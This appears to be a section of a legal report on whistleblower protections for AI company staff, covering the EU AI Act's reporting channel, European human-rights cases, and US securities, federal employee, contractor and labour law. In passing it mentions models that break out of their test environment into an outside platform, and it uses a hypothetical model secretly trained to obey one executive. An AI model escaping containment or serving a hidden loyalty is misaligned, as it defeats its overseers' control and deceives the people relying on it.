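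The AI Act creates several duties that an employee might report a company for breaking. It bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and it bans certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, as well as harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A company whose model is secretly loyal to an executive could plausibly be in breach of these duties.

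But the act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If executives secretly misuse a model that the company has never released, an employee may have to find another EU law that the executives have broken. If the model is due for release next week, the employee can describe a breach of the act that is very likely to occur.

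The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, changed what people can report under Article 87 without changing the article's wording. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An employee who complains in 2026 that an AI exam-marking system lacks the required safeguards may therefore have no breach of the AI Act to report. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

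Even with Article 87, employees still need national law. A directive binds governments, which must write its rules into national legislation, so an employee who sues a private company normally relies on that legislation. If it lists the EU laws it covers and omits the AI Act, the employer may dispute that the employee is protected.

### The AI Office's channel

The AI Office opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. It accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to an AI system the office supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers may write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are.

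AIWI, which gave some advice on the channel's policies, says that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The group could not verify how well these safeguards work in practice.

Members of the public have a separate route, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it is no substitute for this one. It requires complainants to identify themselves and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones.

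The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, made the AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both. The office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. For staff at the biggest AI companies, it is therefore often the right authority for concerns about a finished product as well as the underlying model.

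Reporting to the wrong authority can cause delays. If a national regulator asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the office may supervise, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight member states had notified the Commission of the contact points for such requests by March 2026.

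The office can order a company to preserve documents and give access to its AI systems, and may inspect its premises. These powers weaken the claim that reporting to the office would be futile, though its limited resources support that claim. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in July 2026. That month, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. According to 高, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

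The AI Office's small staff alone would probably not justify going straight to the press, because it is not a particular circumstance of one employee's case. It could support a more specific argument, however. For example, if a company plans to release a dangerous model in five days, the employee can point out that the AI Office allows itself seven working days just to acknowledge a report. The anonymous channel weakens the argument that a risk of retaliation justified going public, because a court may ask why someone who feared exposure did not use it.

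Staff outside the EU may also use the channel, but AIWI notes that doing so gives an employee in California no EU protection against retaliation. The AI Act applies to American companies that sell models in Europe, but most of the people who know about their breaches may work under American law.

### How France and Germany changed the public tier

Article 25 lets member states give people more protection than the directive requires. France used this freedom mainly to widen what people may disclose. Its 2016 whistleblower law, Sapin II, required employees to report first to the employer, then to an authority, and only then to the public, except in cases of grave and imminent danger. A 2022 amendment removed the requirement to report internally first and adopted conditions for public disclosure close to those in Article 15.

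French law also protects people who disclose a threat or harm to the general interest, even if no law has been broken. That could cover an AI employee who reveals that a company is about to release a dangerous but legal model. The employee would still need to meet one of the conditions for going public and to have acted in good faith and without direct payment. When publication would harm national defence or security, the law restricts the exceptions that allow immediate disclosure, which could affect staff who build models for the military.

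Germany kept closer to the directive in its Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023. The act mainly covers crimes, certain lesser offences and breaches of listed laws, so a danger that breaks no rule usually falls outside it. But it makes one condition for going public easier to prove. A person who has reported to an authority may go public if the feedback period ends without news of appropriate follow-up, and does not have to find out whether the authority acted without telling them.

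The German condition on danger is slightly narrower than the directive's, which gives emergencies and irreversible damage only as examples. The German act requires one of these or comparable circumstances. If two employees of the same AI company, one in Paris and one in Berlin, published the same warning about a legal but dangerous model, statutory protection might therefore cover only the employee in Paris.

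### The European Court of Human Rights and the press

Someone whom Article 15 does not protect may still have a claim under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, hears such claims against governments after the national courts have ruled. The court sets no fixed order for reports and weighs the circumstances of each disclosure, but it normally expects people to report to a superior or an authority before going to the media.

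The European Court of Human Rights set out how it decides whistleblower cases in *Guja v. Moldova* in 2008. The Prosecutor General's Office had dismissed Iacob Guja, the head of its press department, for giving a newspaper two letters that suggested political interference in criminal cases. The court considered whether he had another effective way to report, how much the information mattered to the public, and whether it was authentic. It also weighed the harm to his employer, his motives and the severity of the punishment.

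Guja won even though he had not reported the matter elsewhere first. Moldova had no procedure for such reports, and his superior, the Prosecutor General, had known about the letters for months and shown no sign of acting. That reasoning would help an employee whose chief executive already knows about the wrongdoing, but it would help less if the employee could report to an independent authority.

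In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the court applied the same factors to the case of Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a Berlin nursing home. She had repeatedly told managers that staff shortages endangered patients, and then filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of fraud. The company dismissed her without notice, and the German courts upheld the dismissal. The Strasbourg court ruled that Germany had violated her freedom of expression. Prosecutors had dropped the case, but the court held that this did not show her complaint was baseless. Her disclosure was a report to an authority, so the judgment only indirectly supports someone who goes to the press first.

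*Halet v. Luxembourg* is more useful to an AI employee who wants to disclose conduct that is legal. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. A television programme used documents from a former colleague of his to expose multinational companies' tax arrangements. In 2012, after it aired, Halet gave the programme's journalist 14 corporate tax returns and two covering letters. PwC dismissed him. A Luxembourg appeal court fined him €1,000, reasoning that his documents added little new information and that the harm to PwC outweighed their public value.

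A panel of the Strasbourg court agreed with Luxembourg in 2021. In February 2023 the Grand Chamber, which reviews the most important cases, reversed that decision by 12 votes to 5 and awarded Halet €15,000 in damages. It held that information can be valuable to the public even if it contributes to an existing debate. It also accepted that reporting to an authority may achieve nothing when an employer's usual practices are legal, and that going directly to the media can then be justified.

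An employee of an AI company could use that reasoning to defend a warning about a model that is dangerous but breaks no current rule, which Article 15 does not cover. But the outcome is hard to predict. The court gave weight to the harm Halet's disclosure did to PwC and its clients, and a leak of model weights or security weaknesses could do far more damage than 14 tax returns. The employee might also have to wait years for a ruling, since Halet won his case more than ten years after he handed over the documents.

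## US securities law: why reporting inside first can cost protection

Employees who tell their employer first can lose protection for doing so under US securities law, but not under California law or the EU directive. Two federal statutes protect people who report fraud on investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report only internally, but mainly at companies whose shares trade publicly. The Dodd-Frank Act also covers private companies, but it does not protect employees who tell only their employer.

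Suppose an engineer at a private AI company discovers that the chief executive is lying to investors and tells the company's top lawyer. If the company fires the engineer the next day, the engineer may have no claim under either statute. The comparison below is based on *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a government copy of the first statute's whistleblower section, and on GovInfo's text of the second statute.

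| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Companies with registered securities or a duty to file reports with the SEC, their consolidated subsidiaries, and their contractors | Any employer |
| Required recipient | A federal agency, Congress, or a person with authority inside the company | The SEC |
| Internal report alone | Enough | Not enough |
| Deadline | 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it | 6 years from the retaliation or 3 years from learning the key facts, and never more than 10 years |
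| First step | Complaint to the Secretary of Labor | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Back pay | Full, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Press | Not listed | Not listed |

### Sarbanes-Oxley: telling a manager is enough

Section 806 protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. They may report to any recipient in the table. Inside the company, the recipient can be a supervisor or anyone else with authority to investigate, discover or end misconduct.

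If a listed company dismisses an engineer for reporting a suspected fraud only to a manager, the engineer has a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, even if nobody outside the company ever hears about it. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) concerned such an internal report. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports to customers were independent and reflected his own views. UBS dismissed him shortly after he raised a concern inside the bank, and he sued under Sarbanes-Oxley.

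A colleague with no authority over the matter is not a listed recipient, so an engineer who mentions a fraud only in a chat with teammates may have no protection. It would be safer to send the same message to a manager or the chief compliance officer.

If the Secretary of Labor does not decide the complaint within 180 days and the employee takes it to federal court, either side can ask for a jury. As under California's section 1102.5, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must justify the dismissal by clear and convincing evidence. An employee who wins gets the job back, with back pay and legal costs. An arbitration clause cannot keep the case out of court.

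### Digital Realty: telling only the employer

Dodd-Frank offers employees more money and more time to file a claim than Sarbanes-Oxley does, but it forbids retaliation only against a "whistleblower", which it defines as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. One clause forbids employers to punish a whistleblower for making disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including internal reports. For several years courts disagreed about whether this clause protected people who had told only their employer.

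Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty Trust, a real estate investment company, that his supervisor had removed internal controls in breach of Sarbanes-Oxley. He alleged that the company fired him for reporting this. According to SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind*, Somers did not report to the SEC or use the Sarbanes-Oxley complaint process, which has a 180-day deadline. Seven months after losing his job, he sued under Dodd-Frank in a federal court in California.

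The trial court found Dodd-Frank ambiguous and followed an SEC rule that also protected internal reports. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also ruled for Somers. The Second Circuit had reached the same conclusion in another case, while the Fifth Circuit had held that Dodd-Frank protected only people who reported to the SEC.

On 21 February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts must follow a statute's explicit definitions. She added that Congress had strengthened the protection to persuade people to tell the SEC what they knew, though three justices declined to rely on the Senate report she cited for this.

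Somers and the federal government, which supported him, had warned of strange results, such as that auditors and lawyers could lose their jobs for reporting problems inside the company, which they often have a duty to do. The Court answered that they too are protected if they tell the SEC before the retaliation occurs, but this does little for someone whose employer retaliates within hours.

The two also objected that if two people made the same internal report, only the one who also happened to have told the SEC could sue. The Court did not find this strange in a law meant to encourage reports to the SEC. It also thought the clause on internal reports would still have plenty of use. Vanatko (2018) explains in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* that the clause protects people who tell both the company and the SEC and are then punished at work for the internal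 report. Most people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first.

In April 2018 the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial court's ruling in *Somers v. Digital Realty Trust Inc* and sent the case back. Somers had no Dodd-Frank claim, and the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint had passed long before. An employee in his position today could still file a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint if the company is listed and the 180-day deadline has not passed. At a private company, they would have to rely on state law, such as California's section 1102.5.

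The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Digital Realty because it feared that a broader definition would bring more expensive lawsuits. Vanatko notes that other commentators expected the ruling to cost companies more, by giving employees a reason to go straight to the SEC. The incentives support the second prediction, since a careful lawyer would now tell most clients to write to the SEC before saying anything at work. That leaves a well-meaning employer less chance to fix the problem first.

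### How an earlier internal report can still count

The SEC changed its rule in September 2020 to match the judgment. Under the current text, which FindLaw reproduces, a person must give the SEC information in writing before the alleged retaliation to be protected, but they can report internally first.

Dodd-Frank can protect an engineer at a listed company who reports a fraud to a manager on Monday, writes to the SEC on Tuesday and is fired on Wednesday for the internal report. It does not cover a dismissal that happens before the engineer writes to the SEC, even if both happen on the same day. The internal report must also relate to the same subject as the letter, so an old tip to the SEC about accounting does not protect someone who later complains internally about a different matter.

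At a private company, the letter to the SEC may help less. Dodd-Frank covers an internal report only if another law within the SEC's jurisdiction requires or protects it, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports only at the companies it covers. A private AI company could argue that it dismissed the engineer for complaining to the top lawyer and didn't know about the letter. The engineer would have a stronger case with evidence that the company knew about or suspected the letter.

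### The 120-day rule

The SEC pays people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. This could encourage employees to skip internal reporting and try to report to the SEC before their colleagues do. The commission's 120-day rule, set out in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, reduces that incentive.

An employee who reports through the company's internal procedures and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days counts as having told the SEC on the date of the internal report. If a colleague writes to the SEC 50 days after that report, the first employee still counts as having reported first. The employee can also get credit for what the company finds in a resulting investigation and passes on to the SEC.

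On 24 May 2019, the SEC (2019) announced its first award for information that reached it in this way. A whistleblower had sent the company an anonymous tip alleging serious wrongdoing, then sent the same information to the SEC within 120 days. The company investigated and reported the allegations to the SEC, which opened its own investigation and brought a successful case. The whistleblower received more than $4.5 million.

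But the 120-day rule preserves only the employee's claim to an award. Suppose someone reports internally on 1 March, is dismissed on 20 March and writes to the SEC on 1 April. They are within the 120 days and may still receive an award, but they have no Dodd-Frank claim over the dismissal. An employee could easily mistake the 120 days for a period of legal protection.

The rule also covers people who first tell Congress, another federal authority or a state attorney general. In April 2018 the SEC awarded more than $2.2 million to a former company insider who had reported to another federal agency first (SEC, 2018). Someone who tells a journalist before telling the SEC cannot claim the earlier date, because the rule does not cover reports to newspapers.

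Senior officers and compliance staff come closer to being required to report inside first. If they learned of the problem through their role, they generally cannot receive an award until 120 days after informing a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer. If those people already knew, the 120 days run from the day the employee received the information. In March 2020 the SEC (2020) announced a $450,000 award to someone with compliance duties who had reported inside the company and then waited the 120 days.

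They do not have to wait if they reasonably believe that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation, for example by deleting training logs. They also do not have to wait if a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. A danger to the public meets this second exception only if it also threatens money or property. These limits apply only to awards, so a compliance officer at an AI company who goes straight to the SEC may lose the award but is still protected from retaliation.

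### Employers may not insist on hearing first

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the commission about a possible violation, even if a company wants its staff to raise securities problems with management first. The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) says employees can report to the commission before reporting internally, or at the same time.

The SEC has charged companies with violating the rule even when they did not ban reporting outright. It charged the games company Activision Blizzard over separation agreements that allowed former staff to report to the government but required them to notify the company if an agency then asked them for information. It charged Guggenheim Securities over a compliance manual that told employees not to contact any regulator without approval from its legal or compliance department.

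Private companies also have to comply with the rule. In September 2023 the SEC charged Monolith Resources, which was privately held, over its separation agreements. The rule is therefore relevant to AI companies without listed shares, and whistleblowers relied on it in a 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements.

However, only the SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17, so an employee cannot sue under it. The SEC may also act long after the harm. In one case from the SEC's guidance, an employee of a technology company raised concerns that the company was overstating its number of paying customers. A co-founder then removed the employee's access to the company's computer systems. The SEC alleged that the chief executive had restricted this access in August 2019 to stop the employee from contacting the SEC, and later fired the employee. The SEC charged the co-founder in 2022 and added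 charges of impeding and retaliation against the chief executive that December. An AI company's leaders could cut off an engineer's access to evidence just as quickly.

### Tides v Boeing: going to a newspaper

The Ninth Circuit held in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company* (Silverman, 2011) that under Sarbanes-Oxley "leaks to the media are not protected". The *Erhart* court later used the same words in the BofI bank case.

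Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides joined Boeing as auditors in January 2007. Their group checked the computer controls behind the company's financial reporting, which Sarbanes-Oxley requires companies to assess every year. From February, both men complained to managers, mainly that outside contractors were helping to design the controls as well as audit them. They also worried that unauthorised users could change the ratings in Boeing's audit software.

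In April a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left messages for both of them. Neither replied at first, because they hoped to resolve their concerns inside the company. In late May she and a colleague came to Neumann's home uninvited, and Neumann told them about the pressure on auditors to produce good results. Tides contacted her in July, after a performance review that he considered unfounded, and forwarded her work emails and internal documents.

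The newspaper published its article on 17 July. Boeing, which already suspected a leak, monitored the auditors' computers and email. Both auditors later admitted talking to the reporter and giving her company documents. Boeing dismissed them at the end of September and the start of October for breaking its rules on confidential information and contact with the press. They complained to OSHA in December and went to court after more than nine months without a decision.

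The auditors pointed out that the statute protects an employee who acts to "cause information to be provided" to a regulator or Congress, and argued that a newspaper article might do that. The court replied that this reasoning would protect a disclosure to almost anyone, leaving the list of recipients with no purpose. Congress could have added the media to the list, or protected "any disclosure", as it had for federal employees. The court also cited a Senate report as evidence that Congress meant to protect reports to people with the power to act on them.

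This reading of the text is hard to fault. It is less useful to an employee whose managers already know about the fraud and have chosen to do nothing, but that employee can still go to a federal agency. Tides and Neumann had not done so before the article appeared.

The auditors had complained to managers for months before either of them spoke to the press, but under Sarbanes-Oxley this did not protect their disclosures to the newspaper. Although the statute still protected the earlier complaints, Boeing could point to a separate, well-documented reason for dismissing the two men. An engineer in California would face the same difficulty after giving an interview.

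The National Whistleblower Center suggested that a different part of section 806, on helping with legal proceedings about fraud, might protect some disclosures to the media. The judges declined to consider this argument because the auditors had not relied on that part, so it remains open. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in October 2011 (Arnold, *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*).

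### Which AI companies the statutes reach

Dodd-Frank's protection applies to any employer, so staff at every US AI company can use it if they write to the SEC in time. It is less certain for staff abroad because, as the SEC notes, the act does not specify whether the protection applies outside the United States.

Sarbanes-Oxley covers Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, because their shares are listed. It also covers subsidiaries whose finances appear in a listed company's consolidated accounts, such as Google DeepMind.

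Anthropic had filed for a listing by early June 2026, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026). Until the company's shares are registered, an employee who suspects fraud on investors and tells only a manager cannot ordinarily rely on Sarbanes-Oxley for protection, but after registration that internal report is enough. A listing would probably not extend the statute to earlier dismissals. It would give staff more to report, because a listed company must publish regular statements to shareholders, any of which could be misleading.

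OpenAI remains private. It filed confidential preliminary papers with the SEC in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but such a filing does not register a company's shares. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). An OpenAI employee who wants federal protection for reporting a securities violation should therefore write to the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time.

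Section 806 might still protect some OpenAI employees, because it also forbids contractors of a listed company to retaliate, and OpenAI does work for listed companies. An employee on such a project could argue that the statute covers them, but OpenAI would probably reply that the fraud must relate to the customer.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, was due to list on 11 June 2026, according to Dina. Once SpaceX has registered shares, Sarbanes-Oxley covers xAI's staff too, as long as SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts.

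### When misuse of a model is also a securities violation

Both statutes concern fraud, so they cover leadership misconduct at an AI company only when it involves certain kinds of deception or breaks a securities rule. The clearest case is a false statement to investors. Suppose a chief executive tells them that the company tests every model for hidden loyalties, while secretly having one trained to favour the executive's instructions. That lie could be securities fraud if it would matter to someone deciding whether to invest. This also applies when a private company raises money, so a report to the SEC about such a lie at OpenAI could qualify for protection.

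Leaders could also use a model to commit ordinary securities fraud, for example by having it trade on confidential information or invent sales figures for the accounts. An employee's report of this would still concern securities fraud, even though a model had done the work.

The San Francisco engineer's case is harder because the chief executive has most obviously deceived the government customer, rather than shareholders. If the company emailed the customer false assurances to get paid, that may be wire fraud, which Sarbanes-Oxley lists separately from fraud against shareholders. The company might argue that the whole list concerns shareholders because its last item mentions them, but the wording favours the engineer. Dodd-Frank is narrower because it requires a possible violation of the securities laws. An engineer at a listed company might therefore have a Sarbanes-Oxley claim for reporting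 the fraud on the customer, but an engineer at a private company might have no claim under either act.

Other serious misuse may fall outside both statutes. If a chief executive uses the company's model to attack a rival's network or gain political influence without deceiving investors or customers, a report about it does not concern the kind of fraud they cover. A company that releases a dangerous model after describing its risks honestly has not defrauded its shareholders either. Silence about a risk is harder to classify. Companies do not have to tell investors everything, but silence can make an earlier statement misleading.

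The SEC's rule also covers a violation that is "about to occur", which would help an engineer who learns on Monday of a false statement planned for Friday. Sarbanes-Oxley refers to conduct that the employee reasonably believes "constitutes" a violation, so in that case an employer may argue that nothing reportable has happened yet.

An employee can help show that the belief was reasonable by identifying the false statement, who received it and the evidence that it was false. If an engineer writes only that the model is dangerous, the company can argue that the complaint was about safety rather than fraud.

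## US rules for government staff, federal contractors and workers acting together

Several federal laws protect warnings about safety even when nobody has committed fraud, but each covers only certain workers. Suppose three people learn that an AI model failed a safety test before its release: a government scientist, an engineer at a company that sells the model to a federal agency, and an engineer at a company with no government work. If all three call a reporter, only the scientist has a good chance of federal protection. If they instead call an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing in a federal agency, the engineer whose company sells to the agency is probably protected too.

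### Government employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civilian staff of federal agencies. Its main clause, *Title 5, § 2302* of the U.S. Code, protects employees who reveal what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or regulation, serious mismanagement or waste of money, an abuse of authority, or a specific and substantial threat to the public. Employees may make these disclosures to any audience and in any order, so they may go to a newspaper first.

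The act's exception for information that an executive order keeps secret mainly covers classified material. The Supreme Court considered the other exception, for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", in the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who protected passenger flights from hijackers for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the TSA briefed its marshals in July 2003 about an al Qaeda plot to hijack airliners. A few days later it sent MacLean, one of the marshals, a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. He thought this was dangerous, and also illegal, because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights.

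MacLean asked a supervisor, who told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the inspector general's office, where an agent said nothing could be done. He told a reporter at the news network MSNBC only after both conversations. After the story appeared, several members of Congress criticised the cancellations, and the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours.

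The TSA did not at first know who had spoken to MSNBC. In September 2004, MacLean appeared on television in disguise to criticise the marshals' dress code, and colleagues recognised his voice. During the investigation that followed, he admitted that he had also spoken to MSNBC. The TSA dismissed him in April 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified information that its regulations required staff to keep confidential.

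The government argued that these regulations counted as "law". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven of the nine justices, disagreed. The act lets employees report a breach of any "law, rule, or regulation", but the exception in the same sentence mentions only "law", so Congress had apparently left regulations out on purpose. Roberts added that if regulations counted as "law", an agency could escape the act by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing.

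The government also relied on the statute that required the TSA to write the regulations. But that statute left the agency to decide which disclosures would harm transport security, so the Court held that the ban came from the TSA and not from Congress. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Anthony Kennedy dissented on this point. They noted that Congress could easily avoid the result by wording a statute slightly differently.

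MacLean's attempts to report the problem elsewhere played no part in the Court's reasoning, so a marshal who had called MSNBC first could have made the same argument about the word "law". The ruling came almost nine years after the TSA dismissed MacLean. It upheld a decision to send the case back for a finding on whether his disclosure met the act's other conditions, and did not itself give him his job back.

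### A government scientist who tests AI models

Suppose a scientist at a civilian agency finds that a company's unreleased model gives effective help with making a biological weapon, but the agency's leaders tell the company the model has passed. The scientist then calls a reporter. After *MacLean*, an agency regulation against talking to the press would not remove the scientist's protection.

The Trade Secrets Act might prohibit the scientist's disclosure. It penalises federal staff who divulge confidential business information they learned through their work. The appeals court that heard MacLean's case before it reached the Supreme Court gave the act as a clear example of a statute that specifically prohibits disclosure, according to FindLaw's *Robert J. MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security*. The act covers information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus",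 among other things, which could easily include a detailed test report on an unreleased model. The scientist would be safer telling the reporter that the agency had overruled a failed test, without explaining how the model works. Even then, the company might argue that the test result was confidential.

The appeals court held that MacLean's belief that he could lawfully reveal the text message did not excuse him for breaking the TSA's rules. A scientist who makes an honest mistake about the Trade Secrets Act may similarly lose protection, even though a reasonable mistake about the danger would not remove it.

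The strength of the scientist's claim also depends on whose conduct the disclosure exposes. Under the U.S. Code, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer with the same facts could conclude that "the actions of the Government" show the wrongdoing or danger. An agency that hides a failed test fits that wording well. If the agency did its job and only the company misbehaved, the claim looks weaker. The act also excludes disagreement with lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes the disclosure shows one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger.

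The scientist can avoid the trade secret problem by reporting to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal staff. Neither exception applies to reports to these offices. The act also protects disclosures of unclassified information to Congress, and an agency's confidentiality agreement cannot forbid any of these reports.

The act excludes staff of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies. It also excludes people in policy-making posts, and the president may exclude other positions. A scientist who ran the same test at the National Security Agency would have to look for protection in other laws.

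### Staff of federal contractors

An AI company that sells to the federal government comes under one of two similar statutes in the U.S. Code. Title 10, § 4701 covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA, and Title 41, § 4712 is the general statute for federal contractors. Both also cover subcontractors and organisations with federal grants. Neither explicitly requires the employee to work on the government project, so a researcher on a consumer product can use them too.

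A company that lets an agency test its models without a contract or grant is probably not covered by either statute. The Defense Department buys some prototypes through agreements that are not ordinary procurement contracts, and a company could argue that the statutes do not cover these agreements either.

Both statutes protect disclosures to the same recipients:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
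- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress;
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing the contract;
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the company who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

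An employee may start with any of them. The press is not on the list, and a court would probably treat that omission as the Ninth Circuit treated the similar one in *Tides*. The list also covers fewer people inside the company than Sarbanes-Oxley, which includes any supervisor. An engineer who tells only a team leader may have to prove that dealing with misconduct was part of the team leader's job.

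Most of what employees may report has to concern government work: gross mismanagement of a contract or grant, a gross waste of federal money, an abuse of authority relating to the contract, or a breach of law related to it. But Title 10 separately lists "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", without mentioning a contract. An engineer at a defence contractor could therefore report that the company's public chatbot helps people make nerve agents, even if the Pentagon never bought it.

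Title 41 is less clear. It mentions danger just before "a violation of law, rule, or regulation related to a Federal contract", so an employer might argue that the danger must also be related to a federal contract. The more natural reading is that this requirement applies only to the violation.

The danger has to be specific. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* explains that the employee should describe the nature of the harm, its likelihood and when it may occur. Test results and a release date would help a great deal. A general statement that advanced AI could one day kill people would probably fail. However, the danger does not have to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which does not apply here.

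These statutes suit the San Francisco engineer well if the government customer is a federal agency. They define abuse of authority to include an arbitrary use of power that is inconsistent with the successful performance of a contract. A chief executive who secretly trained a model to favour the executive's own instructions would very likely not be properly performing a contract to supply it. The engineer could warn the official who manages the contract, who may be able to delay delivery.

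That official might be involved, since someone in the agency may have asked for the hidden loyalty. The engineer could then report to an inspector general or a member of Congress instead. A company also cannot excuse retaliation by saying a government official requested it, unless the official had authority to give the order and the order left the company no choice.

Both statutes have a large exception for intelligence work. They do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and they do not protect a contractor's employee whose disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities or who discovered the information while providing services to one. If the engineer found the hidden training while preparing the model for the CIA, neither statute would protect the report. An engineer at the same company who found it while working for the Department of Energy's civilian laboratories would have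 a much better claim. Neither statute gives anyone a right to disclose classified information.

An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate and report. The head of the agency can then order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the agency refuses, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can take the company to federal court and ask for a jury. An employment agreement cannot remove these rights.

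### Employees who speak together

Private-sector employees have one federal protection for speaking to the press that does not depend on government contracts. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most of them, whether or not they have a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. The act does not specify whom they must tell, so two engineers who tell a newspaper that their company makes staff work dangerous hours can be protected even if they have not complained to anyone else.

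Usually at least two employees must act together to be protected. One person can qualify by speaking for colleagues or trying to organise them, but not by pursuing a purely personal complaint. Pay, hours and safety at work are the subjects most clearly covered. A case summary from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, 2026), which enforces the act, describes an employer that dismissed someone for circulating a spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries. A court upheld the board's finding that the dismissal was illegal.

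The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, or to effectively recommend such decisions. A senior researcher who only advises junior colleagues may be covered, but a team leader who assigns their work and recommends dismissals probably is not. The act also excludes independent contractors and managers who set company policy. The people best placed to see misconduct by an AI company's leaders may therefore be less likely than other staff to have protection.

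Employees can also lose protection through disloyalty. The Supreme Court set this limit in 1953, in a case about the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company. During a dispute over a new contract, some of the company's technicians handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its television programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Court held that the company could dismiss those technicians because they had attacked its product without connecting the attack to their working conditions.

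Mentioning the dispute helps workers keep legal protection, but it may not be enough. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld protection for satellite television technicians who had told a news programme that their pay scheme pushed them to mislead customers. A year later, another appeals court ruled against workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise. As part of a campaign for paid sick leave, they had put up posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' food. The judges found the posters too disloyal to be protected, even though they concerned a real working condition.

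### Whether a joint warning about a model would count

The act would probably not protect a letter in which 20 engineers say only that their company's model could help terrorists. The letter concerns public safety rather than the engineers' own working conditions, and it criticises the product much as the Charlotte leaflets did.

The engineers would have a better claim if their letter described how the company treated them, for example by ordering staff to approve unfinished tests or threatening people who recorded failures. These are complaints about work, and the model's danger helps explain why they matter. The Washington case supports such a letter, while the sandwich case shows how an employer would attack it. In a careful letter, the engineers would explain the dispute, make only claims they could support, and leave out technical secrets.

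Leaked documents would give the company a separate reason to dismiss the authors, and the board has become more favourable to employers on this point. Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 a new Republican majority overturned a 2023 decision on misconduct during protected activity. Under the 2023 decision, the board considered how serious the misconduct was and where it happened. Under the restored test, it considers whether the employer would have punished the employee for the misconduct anyway. The NLRB's 2023 announcement that it was abandoning that test, *Board Returns to Traditional Standards for Evaluating Employee Misconduct*, said the test made it easier for employers to punish people.

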